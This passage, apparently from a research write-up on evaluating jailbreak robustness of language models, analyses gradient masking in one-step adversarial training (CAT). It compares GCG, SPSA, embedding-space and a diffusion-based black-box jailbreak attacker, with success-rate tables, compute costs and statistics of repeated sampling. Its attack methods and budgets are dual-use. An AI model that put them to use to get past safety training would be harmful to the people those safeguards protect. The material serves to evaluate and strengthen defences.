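| 400 steps, several step sizes, 20 starts | 93 | 39 | 64 |
| SPSA, 20,000 queries | 60 | 22 | 41 |
| Transferred from the original model | – | 24 | 36 |
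| Any of the above | 93 | 39 | 66 |
| 200 steps of ε/10, 10 starts, radius 2ε | 99 | 61 | 90 |
| GCG, text suffixes | 42 | 14 | 9 |

The model is robust on at most 34% of prompts. Testing it with only the training attack would suggest 98%, because that attack breaks just 2% of prompts by the end of training.

The model's results over the course of training show that masking is the cause. On the original model, the one-step attack used in training broke about half of the prompts that at least one attack could break (45 of 93). After 60 updates it still broke about half (20 of 39), so the model had become more robust and the attack was as effective as before relative to the others. By the end it broke 2 of 66. After update 60, the one-step attack succeeded less often while the thorough search succeeded more often.

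Two other rows support this. Adding a random half step doesn't change the one-step attack's success rate on the first two models but raises it from 2% to 18% on the last. SPSA succeeds less often than ten gradient steps on the first two models but more often on the last, 41% against 25%. The long gradient search still succeeds most often, so the gradients have become misleading for short attacks but are not useless.

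Doubling the steps and starts adds just one prompt, so the thorough search has levelled off. SPSA and the transferred attack together add two more. All these attacks could still miss some harmful inputs, so 34% remains an upper bound.

GCG gives the opposite ranking. It breaks five fewer prompts after 360 updates than after 60, so someone who tested only with GCG would choose the later model. That difference could easily be chance, but the rise from 39 to 66 within the radius is far too large to be chance. The model from update 60 is the better choice, and training should have stopped around then or used more steps.

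If the training attack had broken 33 prompts at the end instead of 2, with the rest of the final column unchanged, it would again have found half of the total. That would suggest the attack was too short from the start.

### What the test costs

The 200-step search with ten starts takes 2,000 gradient steps per prompt, or 4,000 passes through the model. For 100 prompts, that is 400,000 passes, more than the 234,000 in CAT's entire training run. The usual text attack, GCG, needs far more computation per prompt. As Nasr and colleagues point out, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which comes to 256,000 forward passes for one prompt. Running the embedding search on all three models in the table would take fewer passes than running GCG on five prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues said they tested their one-step model only with GCG because of the computation required, but a thorough search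 within the training radius would have required much less.

Methods that need less compute are suitable for monitoring. The cosine between a one-step and a ten-step attack takes only a few gradients per prompt, so an evaluator could compute it throughout training and run the full search when the cosine drops. The fast proxies of Beyer and colleagues predict how models rank under attacks that need more compute, but a good ranking across many models can't rule out masking in one of them.

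The number of prompts limits what any of these tests can detect. With 100 prompts, a measured success rate of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. With 40, the margin is about 15 points. Samples of this size are enough to reveal severe masking but not mild masking. Running every attack on the same prompts helps because the evaluator can count the prompts on which one attack succeeds and another fails.

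Language models also choose their replies partly at random, so the result depends on how many an evaluator samples. If k of m sampled replies are harmful, the chance that a random selection of n contains at least one is

$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}$$

Suppose 5 of a model's 512 replies to an attack are harmful. The attack succeeds 1% of the time if it gets one try, 66% of the time if it gets 100, and always if it gets all 512. Each figure is correct for that number of tries, but an attack with 512 tries can't be compared with one that has a single try to look for masking.

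*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare attacks at equal budgets. It also cites earlier work on repeated sampling, which found that optimising further does not make harmful replies more likely for most attacks on language models. Much of these attacks' success comes from the number of tries, with GCG among the few exceptions.

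Judges add errors of their own. When one of the researchers, who did not know which attack or defence had produced each reply, labelled replies that the automatic judge had marked as harmful, the team concluded that automatic judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%. They corrected for this with the judge's precision p, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. If an attack on a task produced K flagged replies, they estimated the chance of a real success as

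$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If the judge's precision is 50%, one flagged reply counts as 0.5 of a success and five count as 0.97, the probability that at least one of them is a real success. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If it wrongly flags the same kind of harmless reply every time, five flagged replies may be no better evidence than one, and the correction for false positives is too small.

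### Towards a standard attack for language models

Limbach and colleagues observe that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and propose a method to fill the gap. A diffusion language model writes prompts for a harmful task, the target model replies, and a judge scores the replies. The diffusion model then trains on pairs of prompts, learning to prefer the one that produced the more harmful reply, and the cycle repeats. The method needs only the target's replies, so it also works on systems that hide their gradients or add a separate filter.

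They gave every attack 512 replies per task. The table shows success rates on 60 tasks that their attacker had trained on. Jailbreak-R1 also trains a language model to write attacks.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 33% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| CAT | 2% | 15% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% |

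CAT removed nearly all of the risk as measured by GCG, but only about a fifth as measured by the new attack. The result was similar on 40 tasks that the attacker had never seen, at 53% for CAT. The gap between the two attacks doesn't show that CAT masked the gradients, because the new attack searches whole prompts and GCG searches only suffixes.

Success rates from different papers are hard to combine even for the same attack. Inpainting broke the CAT model on 12% of tasks here but on 88% in tests by Hu and colleagues. They allowed 1,024 prompts per task instead of 512, and they used different prompts and a different standard for a harmful reply.

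A standard text attack would make such comparisons fairer, but it could not replace the search within the training radius. The text attack uses no gradients, so masking can't stop it, but for the same reason its results can't show whether masking is present. Limbach and colleagues' attacker also has to be retrained for some targets. After training on a weakly defended model, it did poorly against strongly defended ones, and vice versa.
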